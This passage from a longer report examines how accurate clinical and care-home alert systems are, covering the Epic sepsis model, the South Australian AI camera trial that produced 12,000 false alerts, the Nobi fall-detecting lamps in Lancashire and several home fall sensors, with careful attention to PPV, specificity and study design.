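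Measured accuracy depends as much on whether a study counts patients or predictions. For version 2, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts per true one when counting patients and 24 when counting predictions. PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

When Wong and colleagues counted each prediction separately and required sepsis to follow within 12 hours, the positive predictive value (PPV) fell from 13–26% to 3–5%. The AUC fell to 0.75–0.85, a much smaller drop than in Tuttle and colleagues' study. The two studies' results are hard to compare because Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned copy of the model and averaged separate results for each hour of the stay.

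Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that blocked repeat alerts for eight hours. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

A hospital should choose an accuracy figure based on what it plans to do after an alert. The count by patient is a fair guide if a flagged patient goes on a watchlist for the rest of the stay. If a nurse must go to the bedside after each alert because sepsis may be hours away, the count by prediction with a short time limit is better.

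### Ordinary alarms, scores and machine learning

Many hospital alarms sound when one reading, such as heart rate, crosses a fixed limit, without using a prediction model. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compared these alarms with the NEWS score and with a machine-learning program that looked for unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing and activity. The study covered 526 acutely ill Mass General Brigham patients who were receiving hospital-level care at home, which makes it closer to home monitoring than most hospital research. Biofourmis, a remote-monitoring company, funded the study.

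The researchers reviewed the patients' records and counted an alarm as useful if it matched a change in care. The table shows their hourly rates converted to rates per 100 patient-days, and the last column is the number of alarms multiplied by the PPV.

| Type of alarm | Alarms per 100 patient-days | PPV | Useful alarms per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 317 | 7.3% | 23 |
| NEWS | 12 | 24.7% | 3 |
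| Machine learning | 77 | 18.1% | 14 |

NEWS and machine learning greatly reduced the number of alarms and increased the share that were useful, but they also produced fewer useful alarms in total. Some of that drop may be because ordinary alarms sounded several times for the same event. Even so, a ward that switched to NEWS could miss problems that the fixed limits would have caught.

None of the three methods was good at identifying patients who would have a safety problem. The AUC was 0.557 for fixed limits, 0.578 for NEWS and 0.656 for machine learning, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

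NEWS can also produce more alarms than machine learning. In the cardiac arrest study described earlier, NEWS2 produced about 17 times as many alarms as the machine-learning model.

### What accuracy studies cannot show

An accuracy study can show that an alert came before sepsis, but not whether it helped the patient. An alert helps only if someone sees it, believes it and does something they would not otherwise have done. In silent mode, staff do not see the alerts, so they cannot respond. Researchers could record responses to live alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on patients, and Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess those effects.

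Epic has defended version 1 by pointing to hospitals that reported fewer sepsis deaths after introducing it. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study that found 44% lower odds of death. They warn that the study identified patients from billing codes. They also warn that staff who were more alert to sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if care had not improved. Controlled trials are a better test of whether alerts improve care.

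### What carries over to care homes

A care home could not simply install Epic's model, because it uses laboratory results, vital signs and nursing records that hospitals update throughout the day. Few care homes have similar data.

Version 2 was also less accurate for older patients in Tuttle and colleagues' study. Its specificity was 68% among patients over 69 and 99% among those under 34, so it flagged about a third of the older patients who did not develop sepsis. The AUC was 0.75 in the older group and 0.87 in the younger one. Dutta and colleagues found that accuracy was also lower in settings with sicker patients. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They suggest that patients are harder to rank when nearly all of them are at high risk. The same may be true of care home residents, many of whom are frail and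 have several illnesses.

Simple scores such as NEWS are easier to use in a care home because staff can take the readings themselves. The review *Which acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities* describes a 2019 study of 19,604 NEWS scores from 2,424 residents in 46 UK care homes. Scores were high or critically high in 7% of routine checks and 17% of checks that staff made because they were worried about a resident. These figures do not show how many residents with high scores later became seriously ill.

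Adding more triggers to a score can create a lot of work for little gain. Doctors sometimes raise an alert when any single vital sign is extremely abnormal, even if the total score is low. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* examined adding this rule to a score designed for older people. On a 24-bed geriatric ward, the rule would raise about 14 more alarms every ten days or so, of which 13 would be false and one would catch a true event.

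Studies based on hospital records also leave out alerts caused by the equipment itself, which care homes with sensors will face. Dong and Yang describe a hospital study of a wearable patch that produced 972 alerts, with a median of 4.5 per patient per day. Of these, 878 were technical or system alerts and only 94 were about the patient's vital signs. Reviewers judged 33 of the 94 true, 41 false and 20 unclear. The PPV was 35% for vital-sign alerts, but only 3.4% of all alerts pointed to a confirmed problem with a patient.

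## The AI camera trial in two South Australian care homes

From March 2021 to March 2022, SA Health, South Australia's health department, tested AI cameras and microphones in two care homes it ran. The software sent more than 12,000 alerts that nobody could confirm as real events. Staff stopped answering some alerts, including at least one about a resident who had fallen. The department paid the consultancy PwC to evaluate the trial and released the findings in August 2022.

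### Origins in an abuse case

InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022) traces the trial to 2015, when a woman hid a camera in her parent's room at an Adelaide nursing home and recorded abuse by a carer. Frank Pangallo, a member of the state parliament, then campaigned for cameras in residents' bedrooms. His party introduced the health minister to Care Protect, a British company that already monitored care homes, and SA Health hired the company. The first plan was to cover at least five homes with A$500,000 of federal money, according to Aged Care Guide's *CCTV cameras trialled in South Australian aged care facilities*.

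Care Protect withdrew in 2019, and the minister blamed operational and technical issues. Pangallo gave the company's side in a speech to the state parliament (South Australian Hansard, *Aged-Care CCTV*, 2019). He said the department's advisers had rejected the company's A$100 cameras and wanted A$1,000 ones with features such as facial recognition, which would have raised the cost of monitoring from A$20 to more than A$52 per resident per week.

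SA Health replaced Care Protect with a local company, Sturdie Trade Services, and reduced the number of homes to two. The government said it was "investing primarily in the quality of the product", according to *CCTV trial underway in SA* (2021), a news item from the nurses' union, ANMF (SA Branch).

### The homes, the residents and the four triggers

The trial took place in the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital and at Northgate House, a residential mental health service for older people. The system went live at Mount Pleasant on 22 March 2021 and at Northgate a week later.

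Both sites had cameras and microphones in bedrooms and in indoor and outdoor common areas. The bedroom devices ran only with the consent of the resident or a guardian, who could withdraw it at any time. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that consent was given for 41 of the 57 residents. According to South Australian Hansard's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2021), the minister told parliament that several families were reluctant at first but agreed after health staff briefed them. Dementia Australia's *Video surveillance in residential aged care* (2022) notes that residents with dementia may forget that they gave consent, or may later withdraw it.

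The supplier programmed the software to detect falls, calls for help, screams and a category called "assist". When it detected one of these events, it saved the recording from 90 seconds before the event to five minutes after it. The home kept these clips for 60 days and then moved them to an archive for seven years.

### How an alert reached a carer

The software texted an independent monitoring centre outside the home, and the centre telephoned the staff on duty. The minister had described the same arrangement to parliament in July 2020 and said the centre would be open day and night (South Australian Hansard, *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*, 2020).

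Press reports differ on whether anyone viewed the footage before responding to an alert. Aged Care Insite's *Australian-first aged care CCTV trial saw ‘thousands’ of false alerts* (2022) described an alert that went to a staff member "to review the footage". But Ron Alalouff, who summarised PwC's evaluation for the security trade publication IFSEC Insider, wrote that the centre's operators did not view any footage. SA Health's launch statement, reported by Australian Seniors News, supports his account. It described a plain text alert to the centre and recordings in a locked server room at the home. An authorised person could view the recordings later, but they played no part in the immediate response.

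The monitoring centre could therefore only relay alerts. Its operators received a text message with nothing to check it against, so they could not tell a fallen resident from a kneeling carer. The first person who could review an alert was the carer who took the call and went to look. Each false alert the centre passed on meant a phone call to the home and, if staff responded properly, a walk to the room.

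A remote reviewer with access to the clips could probably have dismissed many of these alerts in seconds. But the bedroom cameras also recorded staff washing residents and helping them use the toilet, so the reviewer would have seen that too. A senior staff member could have checked the clips on site, which would have kept the footage inside the home but taken up the time of someone already on shift.

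According to SA Health, the home's own staff were the final recipients of alerts, so a false alert took up their time but did not bring police or an ambulance.

### False alerts and missed events

The 12,000 unconfirmed alerts averaged about 33 a day across the two homes. SA Health and the homes had expected up to 10 a day, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*.

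A small difference in specificity separates those two figures. The 57 residents account for 1,368 resident-hours a day, so 33 false alerts a day means a false alert in about 2.4% of resident-hours, or a specificity of 97.6%. A specificity of 99.3% would have kept the homes within their limit of 10. The conversion is rough because some alerts came from common areas and several could come from the same hour.

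If each check took five minutes, 33 checks a day would take two and three quarter hours of staff time across the two homes. The alerts were not spread evenly over the year, however. Staff told PwC that they were overwhelmed in the first few months, and a later software change caused another surge. InDaily also lists complaints that answering false alerts delayed residents' care and disrupted the giving of medicines.

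The system also missed most of the events it was meant to detect. Alalouff reports that it detected less than 2% of actual events between July and December 2021, and 22% between January and March 2022. These figures contradict Crikey's (2022) statement that the system accurately detected real falls and calls for help. Even the 22% may be too high, since a fall that neither the software nor the staff noticed would not appear in the count.

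By a rough estimate, the system's PPV for falls would have been 0.3%. At 7.76 falls per 1,000 resident-days, the rate used earlier for the invented 50-room home, 57 residents would have about 160 falls a year. If the system had detected 22% of them all year, it would have sent about 35 true fall alerts alongside the 12,000 others. Counting confirmed calls for help as true alerts would raise the PPV somewhat, and the much lower detection rate in 2021 would reduce it.

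The 12,000 alerts may include a few real events. PwC counted alerts that were "not verified as 'true events'", and by the last months staff were no longer answering every alert. If nobody went to the room or checked the recording later, a real event could have been counted as unverified. There cannot have been many, because staff checked alerts for most of the year and found few real events.

During the trial, the homes gained a way to pause the alerts, and staff used it 18 times when there were too many to handle. Pausing gave staff time to work, but it also blocked any alert about a real fall.

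The unanswered alert that turned out to be a real fall came in the final months, when the software was most accurate. Chris Picton, who was health minister by the time the evaluation came out, described alert fatigue, saying that staff had stopped responding because the system had become "the boy who cried wolf". PwC wrote that staff were "no longer able to respond to every alert", which suggests that they ran out of time. Both may have been true. Fewer false alerts would have helped in either case, whereas extra staff would have helped only with the lack of time.

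### Why the software mistook ordinary care for emergencies

Many of the false alerts occurred because the software classified a carer's kneeling as a fall. Carers often drop to one knee, a posture nurses call the knight's position, to help a resident who is sitting or lying down.

In October 2021, after months of false alerts, the supplier tried to fix the problem by adding a "sit fall" category meant to recognise crouching. InnovationAus reports that the software then also classified kneeling carers as falls, and false alerts rose sharply. PwC noted that the system was detecting movements it had been programmed to detect. It had identified the posture correctly, but there was no emergency, as when a bed-exit alarm sounds because a resident has got up safely.

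Sound caused problems from the first days of the trial. The minister told parliament in March 2021 that flicking a bin liner had set off the sensors, according to South Australian Hansard's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2021). The supplier later made the microphones less sensitive because the homes were noisier than it had allowed for. Residents who often called out or shouted also set off more alerts, which may have particularly affected Northgate House, where residents had mental health conditions.

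The software mistook objects, such as a coat draped over a chair, for people until the supplier patched it. Clutter and moving the furniture both led to more alerts. When several people were in a room, a carer's body could hide a resident from the camera, which helps to explain why the system missed real falls despite sending so many false alerts. The supplier installed extra cameras to cover blind spots.

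Some of these faults came from how the supplier prepared the software. PwC reported concerns from the outset that the programmed events did not match the way residents at these homes usually moved. The supplier's staff demonstrated movements at the homes to train the system, but a healthy adult acting out a fall moves differently from a frail resident. Calibration took four months and shortened the active trial, according to the government's written reply in South Australian Hansard's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*. PwC advised more thorough testing in realistic conditions before installing such a system throughout a home. Running the system in silent mode for a period would have been one way to do that.

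### The "violence" alert

The "assist" category was originally called "violence". Staff objected to that name because false alerts were so common that a carer helping a resident could trigger a message implying she was attacking him, and the monitoring centre would then ring her colleagues about it. Changing the name removed that implication but did not make the alerts more accurate.

It also made the purpose of the trial less clear. The campaign for cameras had begun with a case of abuse, yet three of the four triggers were general signs that a resident needed help, and the fourth no longer mentioned violence. PwC concluded that cameras for safety and cameras for detecting abuse need different systems, according to National Seniors' *Aged care CCTV trial 'failures' reported*. One reason is that the carer on duty should respond to a fall but may be the wrong person to investigate an alert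 about abuse, because the alert could be about her or a colleague.

Crikey reports that only a third of staff told PwC they had felt "a bit or very ready" when the trial began, and some people who joined later did not know it was running.

### How people judged the trial

Picton called the trial "botched" and blamed the previous government, which had started it. Pangallo, who had wanted cameras all along, called it an "unmitigated disaster" and said the government had ignored his party's warnings. The nurses' union, ANMF (SA Branch), said in *12,000 false alerts in failed CCTV aged care trial* (2022) that the money would have been better spent on staff, training and pay. All three had political or professional reasons to be harsh, but PwC also found that the system never became accurate enough for the staff and managers who had to use it.

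Penny Pratt, ageing spokesperson for the party that had launched the trial, defended it. She said that some residents had been "over attended to" and that this was better than doing nothing. PwC's findings partly support her, since residents were generally unconcerned about the false alerts and some found the extra attention comforting. A resident who spends much of the day alone may welcome a carer who looks in because of a false alert. But her argument leaves out the other residents, whose care had to wait while the carer answered the alert.

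Crikey reports that surveys of staff and families found no significant concern about the privacy or security of the footage. The union, however, says that many staff were uneasy about how the devices affected residents' dignity, and were less worried about being watched themselves.

Outside organisations also drew different conclusions. Slater (2022) wrote *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care* for COTA SA, an older people's organisation that had supported the trial. She judged the technology not yet fit for purpose but thought the trial had provided useful lessons. Dementia Australia cited PwC's evaluation as a sign that video surveillance may disrupt care and make it worse overall. Staff did report disruption, but PwC found no evidence that the system had improved or worsened the quality or safety of care.

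The trial cost A$839,564, or nearly A$15,000 per resident, against a budget of A$785,000. SA Health left the equipment in place but switched it off. It then asked the public about other technology, and more than half of those who gave a view preferred wearable devices to cameras, according to Aged Care Guide's *How staff and families differ on CCTV in aged care facilities*. Wearables would avoid filming residents in their bedrooms, but they can also produce large numbers of false alarms.

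### What a trial without a comparison group can show

The trial is good evidence about workload. Staff received about three times as many false alerts as their managers had planned for, paused the system and left at least one true alert unanswered. These findings don't need a comparison group, because there would have been no such alerts without the system.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the technology. PwC said that it had not assessed the software's capability, and that the project may have allowed too little time to adapt the software to aged care. The rise in detection from under 2% to 22% might reflect better software, extra cameras or a different mix of events, and the trial could not separate these causes. Its figures also do not apply to newer products, such as the one Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues studied in England for *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South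 Cumbria*.

The trial also cannot show whether residents were safer with the system or without it. The resident whose alert went unanswered might have waited just as long in a home with no cameras. She was worse off only if false alerts kept staff away from her, or if staff checked on her less often because they were relying on the system. Staff on their normal rounds might also have been just as quick to find the residents whose falls the system detected. To find out, SA Health would have needed to record how long residents lay on the floor before help came, and compare those times with times from the same homes before the trial or from similar homes without cameras.

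## Evaluations of fall and activity sensors in care homes, private homes and mental health wards

Between July 2024 and November 2025, the Lancashire and South Cumbria Integrated Care Board, an NHS body in north-west England, installed about 800 fall-detecting ceiling lamps in care homes and evaluated them with a team from Lancaster University. The 2026 report, by Capstick and colleagues, covers far more rooms than the South Australian trial did and describes how staff used footage to decide whether a resident needed an ambulance. Falls, response times and ambulance call-outs all dropped after the lamps went live. The ambulance figures are based on a comparison with other homes, but those for falls and response times only compare the same rooms before and after launch.

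### The lamp and the sensors that came before it

The supplier, Nobi, builds a camera, a radar sensor and a processor into a ceiling light. Software in the lamp analyses the pictures and alerts staff on their phones when it detects a fall. A soft light comes on when a resident gets out of bed at night. Homes can also switch on alerts for residents who sit on the edge of the bed or get up. Each resident chooses whether staff see full pictures, a stick figure or no picture after a fall.

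Before trying the lamps, the board gave homes cheaper radar sensors in July 2023. The homes soon reported false alerts and significant alarm fatigue, and staff said the sensors added to their work without enough benefit. The board looked for a more accurate system because of these problems, so it is surprising that the evaluation of the lamps did not count false alerts.

### Silent mode and the staged launch

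Before a home received any lamps, an installation company tested the Wi-Fi in its bedrooms. Some homes took months to fix weak spots, and those that could not fix them did not receive lamps. Kendal Care Home, which has 120 rooms, spent £7,000 on its Wi-Fi.

The lamps then ran in a silent mode, which Nobi calls learning mode, where they mapped the room and recorded falls but sent no alerts. During this time, staff learned to use the app and practised responding to simulated falls. A home could go live only after its lamps had stayed connected 99% of the time over a sustained period and its staff had finished training. Nobi watched the settings closely for the first two weeks. After that, the board met every month to review the lamps' performance and any home where staff took more than ten minutes to respond.

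The board used silent mode mainly to test connections and train staff. Its conditions for going live covered infrastructure, training and clinical safety, but Capstick and colleagues mention no limit on false alerts. Checking each fall recorded in silent mode against the footage or the home's incident reports would have given the board a false-alert rate before any alert reached a carer.

Silent mode also has a drawback for residents, because staff get no alert when one of them falls. Residents spent an average of about a month in this mode. Those who fell during it waited an average of 11 minutes for staff to help, and the longest wait was 338 minutes. A longer test gives a home better data but leaves more falls unreported, so the home needs to keep up its usual checks during the test.

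### Falls and response times before and after launch

The data on falls and response times came from the lamps themselves. The table covers the 628 residents who had a lamp both while it was in silent mode and after it went live.

| | Silent mode | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Average time observed | 36 days | 196 days |
| Recorded falls per resident per month | 1.85 | 1.06 |
| Falls per resident per month, adjusted | 1.85 | about 1.28 |
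| Average response time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |

Capstick and colleagues' figure of 1.28 for the live period is an estimate from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between dates and between residents. In the model, the lamps account for a drop of 31% to 32%. The recorded average fell further, to 1.06, but part of that drop was due to who was in the rooms and when.

Using the same lamps for both periods was a sound choice. Capstick and colleagues summarise an earlier evaluation of Nobi lamps in seven Suffolk homes, where recorded falls went up. The evaluator put this down to the lamps detecting falls that nobody had seen. A silent-mode baseline largely avoids that problem because the lamps can record unseen falls in both periods.

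However, the evaluation describes no independent check that the recorded falls were real. A rate of 1.85 a month is about 61 falls per 1,000 resident-days, roughly eight times the 7.76 found in the aged care study cited earlier. Some of the difference is expected because managers put the lamps in the rooms of residents they thought most likely to fall. The lamps also detected falls that staff had missed, including those of a woman with unexplained bruises who was regularly falling at night and getting herself back to bed.

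The count may also include events that were not falls. The manager at Kendal said a lamp reported a fall when a man with Parkinson's disease knelt to look under his bed. In Kendal's incident reports, residents whose rooms later received lamps had about 0.63 falls a month, a third of the rate that lamps recorded in silent mode across all the homes. The gap could come from falls that staff missed, false detections or differences between Kendal and the other homes.

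If the silent-mode count included false detections, some of the later drop may be a drop in false detections. Staff can press a button to pause the lamp while cleaners are in the room. According to Lancaster University's *Functionalities of the Nobi device*, closing a fall alert in the app also pauses detection in that room, for 15 minutes by default. Detection was probably paused less often in silent mode, because staff had no alerts to close and less reason to press the button. Repeated detections of one fall cannot explain the whole drop, because the odds of a resident having any recorded fall on a given day also dropped by 33%. However, false detections of cleaners or people kneeling may still have contributed.

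The choice of residents creates another problem. People who have just had a run of falls tend to have fewer afterwards, even if nobody does anything, because some of the run was bad luck. Following the same residents over time does not remove this effect. Capstick and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after design assumes nothing else relevant changed, and recommend a control group for future work.

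The small Kendal evaluation compared 21 rooms with lamps and 80 without, using staff incident reports from the three months before and after installation. Falls rose from 0.30 to about 0.55 per resident per month in the rooms without lamps, but barely changed in those with lamps, from 0.63 to about 0.66. (The evaluation labels these as daily rates, but they match the total number of falls only if they are monthly.) The difference favours the lamps, but the residents with lamps started with about twice the fall rate and were more likely to have a neurological illness such as dementia. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a review of research on other devices, found that the evidence did not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries.

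The faster response is easier to believe, since staff received alerts in only one of the two periods, but the size of the improvement is less certain. Response times ranged from about one second to several hours in both periods, so a few very long waits strongly affect the averages. One response took 362 minutes even with the alerts on. A response within a second means that someone was already in the room or that the resident had not really fallen. The board's monthly scrutiny of slow homes may also have shortened response times.

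### Ambulance call-outs compared with other homes

Capstick and colleagues compared ambulance call-outs at 57 homes with lamps and 371 without. They measured how call-outs changed in each home after its lamps went live and subtracted the change in the other homes over the same period. This removes influences that affect all homes equally, such as a bad winter. The call-out data came from the ambulance service, so they did not depend on the lamps' accuracy.

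The last column shows how likely a difference at least this large would be if the lamps had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if that probability is below 0.05.

| Type of call-out | Before, per home per month | Estimated change | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.58 | −1.48 | 0.053 |
| Advice by phone only | 1.30 | −0.27 | 0.151 |
| Crew treated the resident at the home | 1.72 | −0.37 | 0.302 |
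| Crew took the resident to hospital | 3.56 | −0.84 | 0.040 |

The 23% drop in all call-outs narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the executive summary describes the results as statistically significant. The figures are consistent with anything from about three fewer call-outs per home per month to no change. The 24% drop in hospital journeys only just meets the threshold, and it is one of four results tested.

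The board chose these homes because they had many emergency calls for falls. It used six months of ambulance data and generally offered lamps to homes where such calls exceeded 22% of the number of beds. A home picked after an unusually bad six months will probably have fewer calls in the next six, with or without lamps, and most of the comparison homes had not been picked this way. Capstick and colleagues noticed that call-outs seemed to start declining shortly before the lamps went live. They suggest that staff training may explain this, but the decline could also reflect some homes returning to normal after a bad period.

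The homes with lamps were also larger, averaging 47 beds compared with 31. Another 11 homes had lamps but were left out because they had no recorded call-outs, which is odd for a programme aimed at homes that often called ambulances.

The drops in falls and ambulance call-outs are not directly comparable, although Capstick and colleagues argue that their similar size makes the ambulance result plausible. The 31% drop applies to falls in rooms with lamps, which were only about a fifth of the rooms in each home, while the 23% drop applies to call-outs for any reason from the whole home. For fewer falls alone to produce the 23% drop, falls in the rooms with lamps would need to have caused about three quarters of the home's call-outs. Something else probably contributed, such as staff using footage to avoid unnecessary calls, or homes returning to their usual level after a bad period.

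In the two scenarios that Capstick and colleagues consider most realistic, the lamps save the NHS an estimated £490,000 to £1.49 million a year across the 57 homes, after subtracting the lamps' cost. The savings are smaller if some of the drop in hospital journeys would have happened anyway.

### How staff use footage to decide about an ambulance

When nobody saw a resident fall, carers often cannot tell whether the resident hit their head. This matters most for people on blood thinners, who can bleed dangerously inside the skull. One manager said her home used to call an ambulance after every unwitnessed fall by a resident on these drugs. Staff now watch the recording first and call fewer ambulances because they can see whether a head injury is likely.

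This is a full review as the term is used here, because the carer goes to the resident, has evidence about what happened and can decide not to call for help. The footage can also support calling. At another home, staff answered an alert and found a resident already on her feet, denying that she had fallen. The recording showed that she had, and she was taking blood thinners. Without the recording, staff might reasonably have closed the alert as false.

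Footage also helps staff distinguish a fall from a deliberate movement. Several homes described residents who lower themselves to the floor on purpose. Staff would previously have had to treat this as an unwitnessed fall. The manager at Kendal said that paramedics used the lamp's data to judge how serious a fall was, and that this had kept some residents out of hospital.

How useful the review is depends on what the resident has agreed to share. If the resident chose "no image", staff have nothing to watch. A stick figure can show how a person fell, but the background is static and empty, so staff may not see what the resident hit. Lancaster University lists blurred video as a planned feature, partly to reduce unnecessary trips to hospital. One manager complained that recordings were often too short, and that residents had sometimes returned to their armchair before staff arrived.

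Capstick and colleagues recommend that staff use playback when they call the emergency services. They did not measure how often staff decided against an ambulance because of the footage, or how many of those residents later proved to be injured. A drop in hospital journeys is good only if the residents who stayed at the home did not need to go. In one home, a delay in spotting a bruised hip led managers to retrain staff on handovers and on reporting suspected injuries. Capstick and colleagues suggest linking the lamps' records to hospital records to estimate costs. The linked records could also be used to check for missed injuries.

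### What staff said about false and missed alerts

Staff generally liked the lamps. In a survey with 169 staff responses, 84% found it easy to respond to fall alerts and 70% said the lamps had made their job easier. But there were complaints about false alerts. Cleaners and other staff triggered alerts, and when a home turned on bed alerts, an arm or leg hanging over the side of the bed could trigger one. One manager said staff then had to work out whether the resident was getting up.

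Some staff also reported that lamps had missed falls. Capstick and colleagues think unstable Wi-Fi may be the reason. These reports contradict the claim, repeated in the evaluation's introduction, that the lamps had detected falls with "100% accuracy" at earlier UK pilot sites. The evaluation does not give the number of missed falls.

It also does not give a false-alert rate, a PPV or a total number of alerts. If every fall in the lamps' records led to an alert, a home with ten lamps would have received about 11 fall alerts a month, or one every three days. That would be far fewer than the 33 false alerts a day at the two South Australian homes. But the records may leave out alerts that staff dismissed, and they do not cover bed alerts, which could easily be more common.

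Missed falls matter more when a lamp replaces one-to-one care. In a separate project at three providers, managers cut overnight one-to-one care for six residents, saving about £467,000 a year. Elsewhere, a home tried removing one-to-one care from a resident at high risk of falling, and the resident wandered out of the bedroom and fell. The lamps cover only bedrooms and some bathrooms, so even a perfectly accurate one could not have monitored the resident in the corridor. In the manager survey, 89% of homes had not reduced one-to-one care.

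### Neo Care: a device that listens for falls at home

Private homes usually have no carer nearby to check on an alert. Neo Care, an Australian start-up, tried to solve this with a device that looks like a smart speaker and listens for sounds such as a thud, a cry or breaking glass. When software classifies a sound as worrying, the device asks whether the resident is all right. If the resident needs help or does not answer, the device rings a relative or carer.

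*In-Home Evaluation of the Neo Care Artificial Intelligence Sound-Based Fall Detection System* (Maher, Dankiw and colleagues, 2024) tested the system for 12 weeks in 18 households in Adelaide. All the main participants were over 65 and had fallen in the past year. Participants kept a log of falls and other worrying events, which the researchers compared with server records from the company behind the system. The company was a partner in the study.

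The device activated 4,939 times. Nine activations followed a fall, and the other 4,930 followed everyday sounds, including barking dogs and the television. The PPV was about 0.2%. Each household had more than three false activations a day on average, and in many of them the device interrupted to ask if someone was hurt.

Maher and colleagues report a specificity of 6.8%, far below the figures for other systems, but they calculated it only from the 5,300 sounds that the device had already picked out as potentially important. This excludes hours of ordinary quiet. If the devices had run all the time, the specificity per household-hour would be at least 86%, which would still be far too low for an event as rare as a fall.

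The device detected 9 of 12 falls, a sensitivity of 75%, although with so few falls the true figure could be from 43% to 95%. The 12 exclude ten events that happened while a device was disconnected. Some devices had lost Wi-Fi, but participants had switched others off, for example because they were tired of false activations. If those ten events count as missed, the device detected 9 of 22 indoor events, or 41%. False alerts had reduced the number of real falls the system could detect, as they did when staff paused alerts in South Australia.

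The voice check worked poorly as a review. After the nine falls the device detected, it rang a carer four times and correctly took no action once. It failed to ring when one resident said she needed help, and technical faults stopped it from questioning the resident after the other three. After false activations, it sometimes failed to hear or understand a resident who said all was well, and rang a carer anyway. It is unclear how often this happened because the published figures are inconsistent. The count of correct decisions not to ring implies a specificity of about 29% for this step, but the paper reports 17%.

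Even so, interviewees said the device made them feel more secure, and they liked not having to wear anything. Only eight participants and one relative agreed to an interview, so these views may be more favourable than average. The trial also excluded people with dementia or serious hearing or speech problems, who would find it hardest to answer the device's questions.

### Alert patterns and changes in routine

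*A mixed methods exploration of temporospatial fall alert patterns* (Afzal, Nguyen and Lau, 2025), a study from Macquarie University in Sydney, recorded when and where fall sensors raised alerts in 31 Australian households. In residential care homes, most alerts came from bedrooms at night. In retirement villages, they were spread more evenly through the day, and private homes had the fewest. These patterns do not necessarily show when and where people fell.

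The researchers interviewed 14 older people and nine carers to help explain these patterns. They linked the night-time alerts in care homes to physical frailty and cognitive decline. In retirement villages, pets and ordinary daily activities also set off the sensors, so some of the daytime alerts there were false. In private homes, detection was harder at night when couples shared a bedroom. A manager who moved staff to the hours with the most alerts could therefore be responding partly to false ones, so homes would need to confirm which alerts followed a fall before using such patterns to plan shifts.

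Gaps in coverage are another difficulty in private homes. Science Norway reports that staff and relatives interviewed about fall sensors in the municipality of Ulstein saw clear benefits but said that false alarms and coverage gaps reduced their trust.

Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested a system designed to detect gradual changes rather than falls. *Smarter Safer Homes to Support Older People Living in Their Own Homes* (Zhang, Higgins and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that randomly assigned 98 people to have sensors and 97 to receive usual care alone. All were 65 or over and received care services at home. Motion, door, power and bed sensors measured activities such as preparing meals, washing and moving around. The system sent data to the care provider once a day, so it could not summon help in an emergency.

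For the first 21 days, the system measured each person's usual level of activity. After that, it marked a day's score orange if it was more than one standard deviation from that person's average and red if more than two. The standard deviation measures how much a person's scores normally vary. A worker at the care provider could see these flags on a web page and decide whether to ring or visit.

Those thresholds would produce many flags even if nothing was wrong. If a healthy person's scores follow a bell curve, about 32% will be more than one standard deviation from the average and about 5% more than two. The system scored six areas of daily life. If the six varied independently, a person whose health had not changed would have at least one orange or red flag on about 90% of days, and at least one red flag on 24%. On an average day, about 24 of the 98 people would have a red flag. In practice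 the scores probably rise and fall together, so the flags would fall on fewer days. Half of the flags would be for unusually high activity, which is rarely a reason to worry.

Zhang and colleagues recorded how often providers checked the system, how many triggers it produced and whether staff contacted the person. This information is useful because most fall studies don't follow alerts through to a human decision. But a trigger could be correct even if staff didn't contact the person. For example, if a woman cooks less because her daughter is visiting, her routine has changed, but a worker who knows about the visit can rightly ignore the trigger.

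The sensors improved quality of life related to social care among people receiving the government's Home Care Packages. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit in their secondary measures, which included depression and use of health services. But they concluded that the sensors had helped people stay in their own homes for longer. Participants knew whether they had sensors, which may have affected their answers to questions about their lives.

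### Cameras on mental health wards

Staff on mental health wards regularly check patients who may harm themselves, including at night. Many English wards have used Oxehealth's Oxevision system to help with these checks. An infrared-sensitive camera in the bedroom measures the patient's pulse and breathing. Staff can view a short video before taking a reading, and the system can alert them to events such as a long stay in the bathroom.

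Like a bed-exit alarm, a bathroom alert can be accurate even when the patient is in no danger. To judge such alerts, a ward needs to know how many led staff to a patient in danger, as well as how accurately the camera measures time or pulse. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives in inpatient and acute mental health settings* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on cameras and other monitoring, found too little evidence to conclude that the technology improved safety or reduced costs.

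Patients have objected strongly to cameras in their bedrooms. The campaign group Stop Oxevision argues that wards have used the system without proper consent, and that being watched can be especially distressing for people with a history of abuse or paranoia. Consent is difficult because many patients are detained by law and may fear that refusing will count against them. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (2025) advises wards to seek consent and to decide for each patient whether to use such systems.

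A reviewer who can see the bedroom can dismiss a false alert at night without waking the patient. But this intrudes more on privacy than the system in the Lancashire care homes, where residents could choose a stick figure or no picture. If a ward gives patients a real choice about cameras, some rooms won't have them, and staff will still have to check those patients in person.

### Which evaluations counted false alerts

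Two smaller studies checked whether alerts were false, which the Lancashire evaluation did not do. *Using Low-Resolution Non-Invasive Infrared Sensors to Classify Activities and Falls* describes a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of about 91% on laboratory data. In real use in 2019, it raised 12 fall alerts, and a call centre checked each one. Eleven were false, with causes including cleaning and moving a cooker. The twelfth was a minor fall, and the person needed no help.

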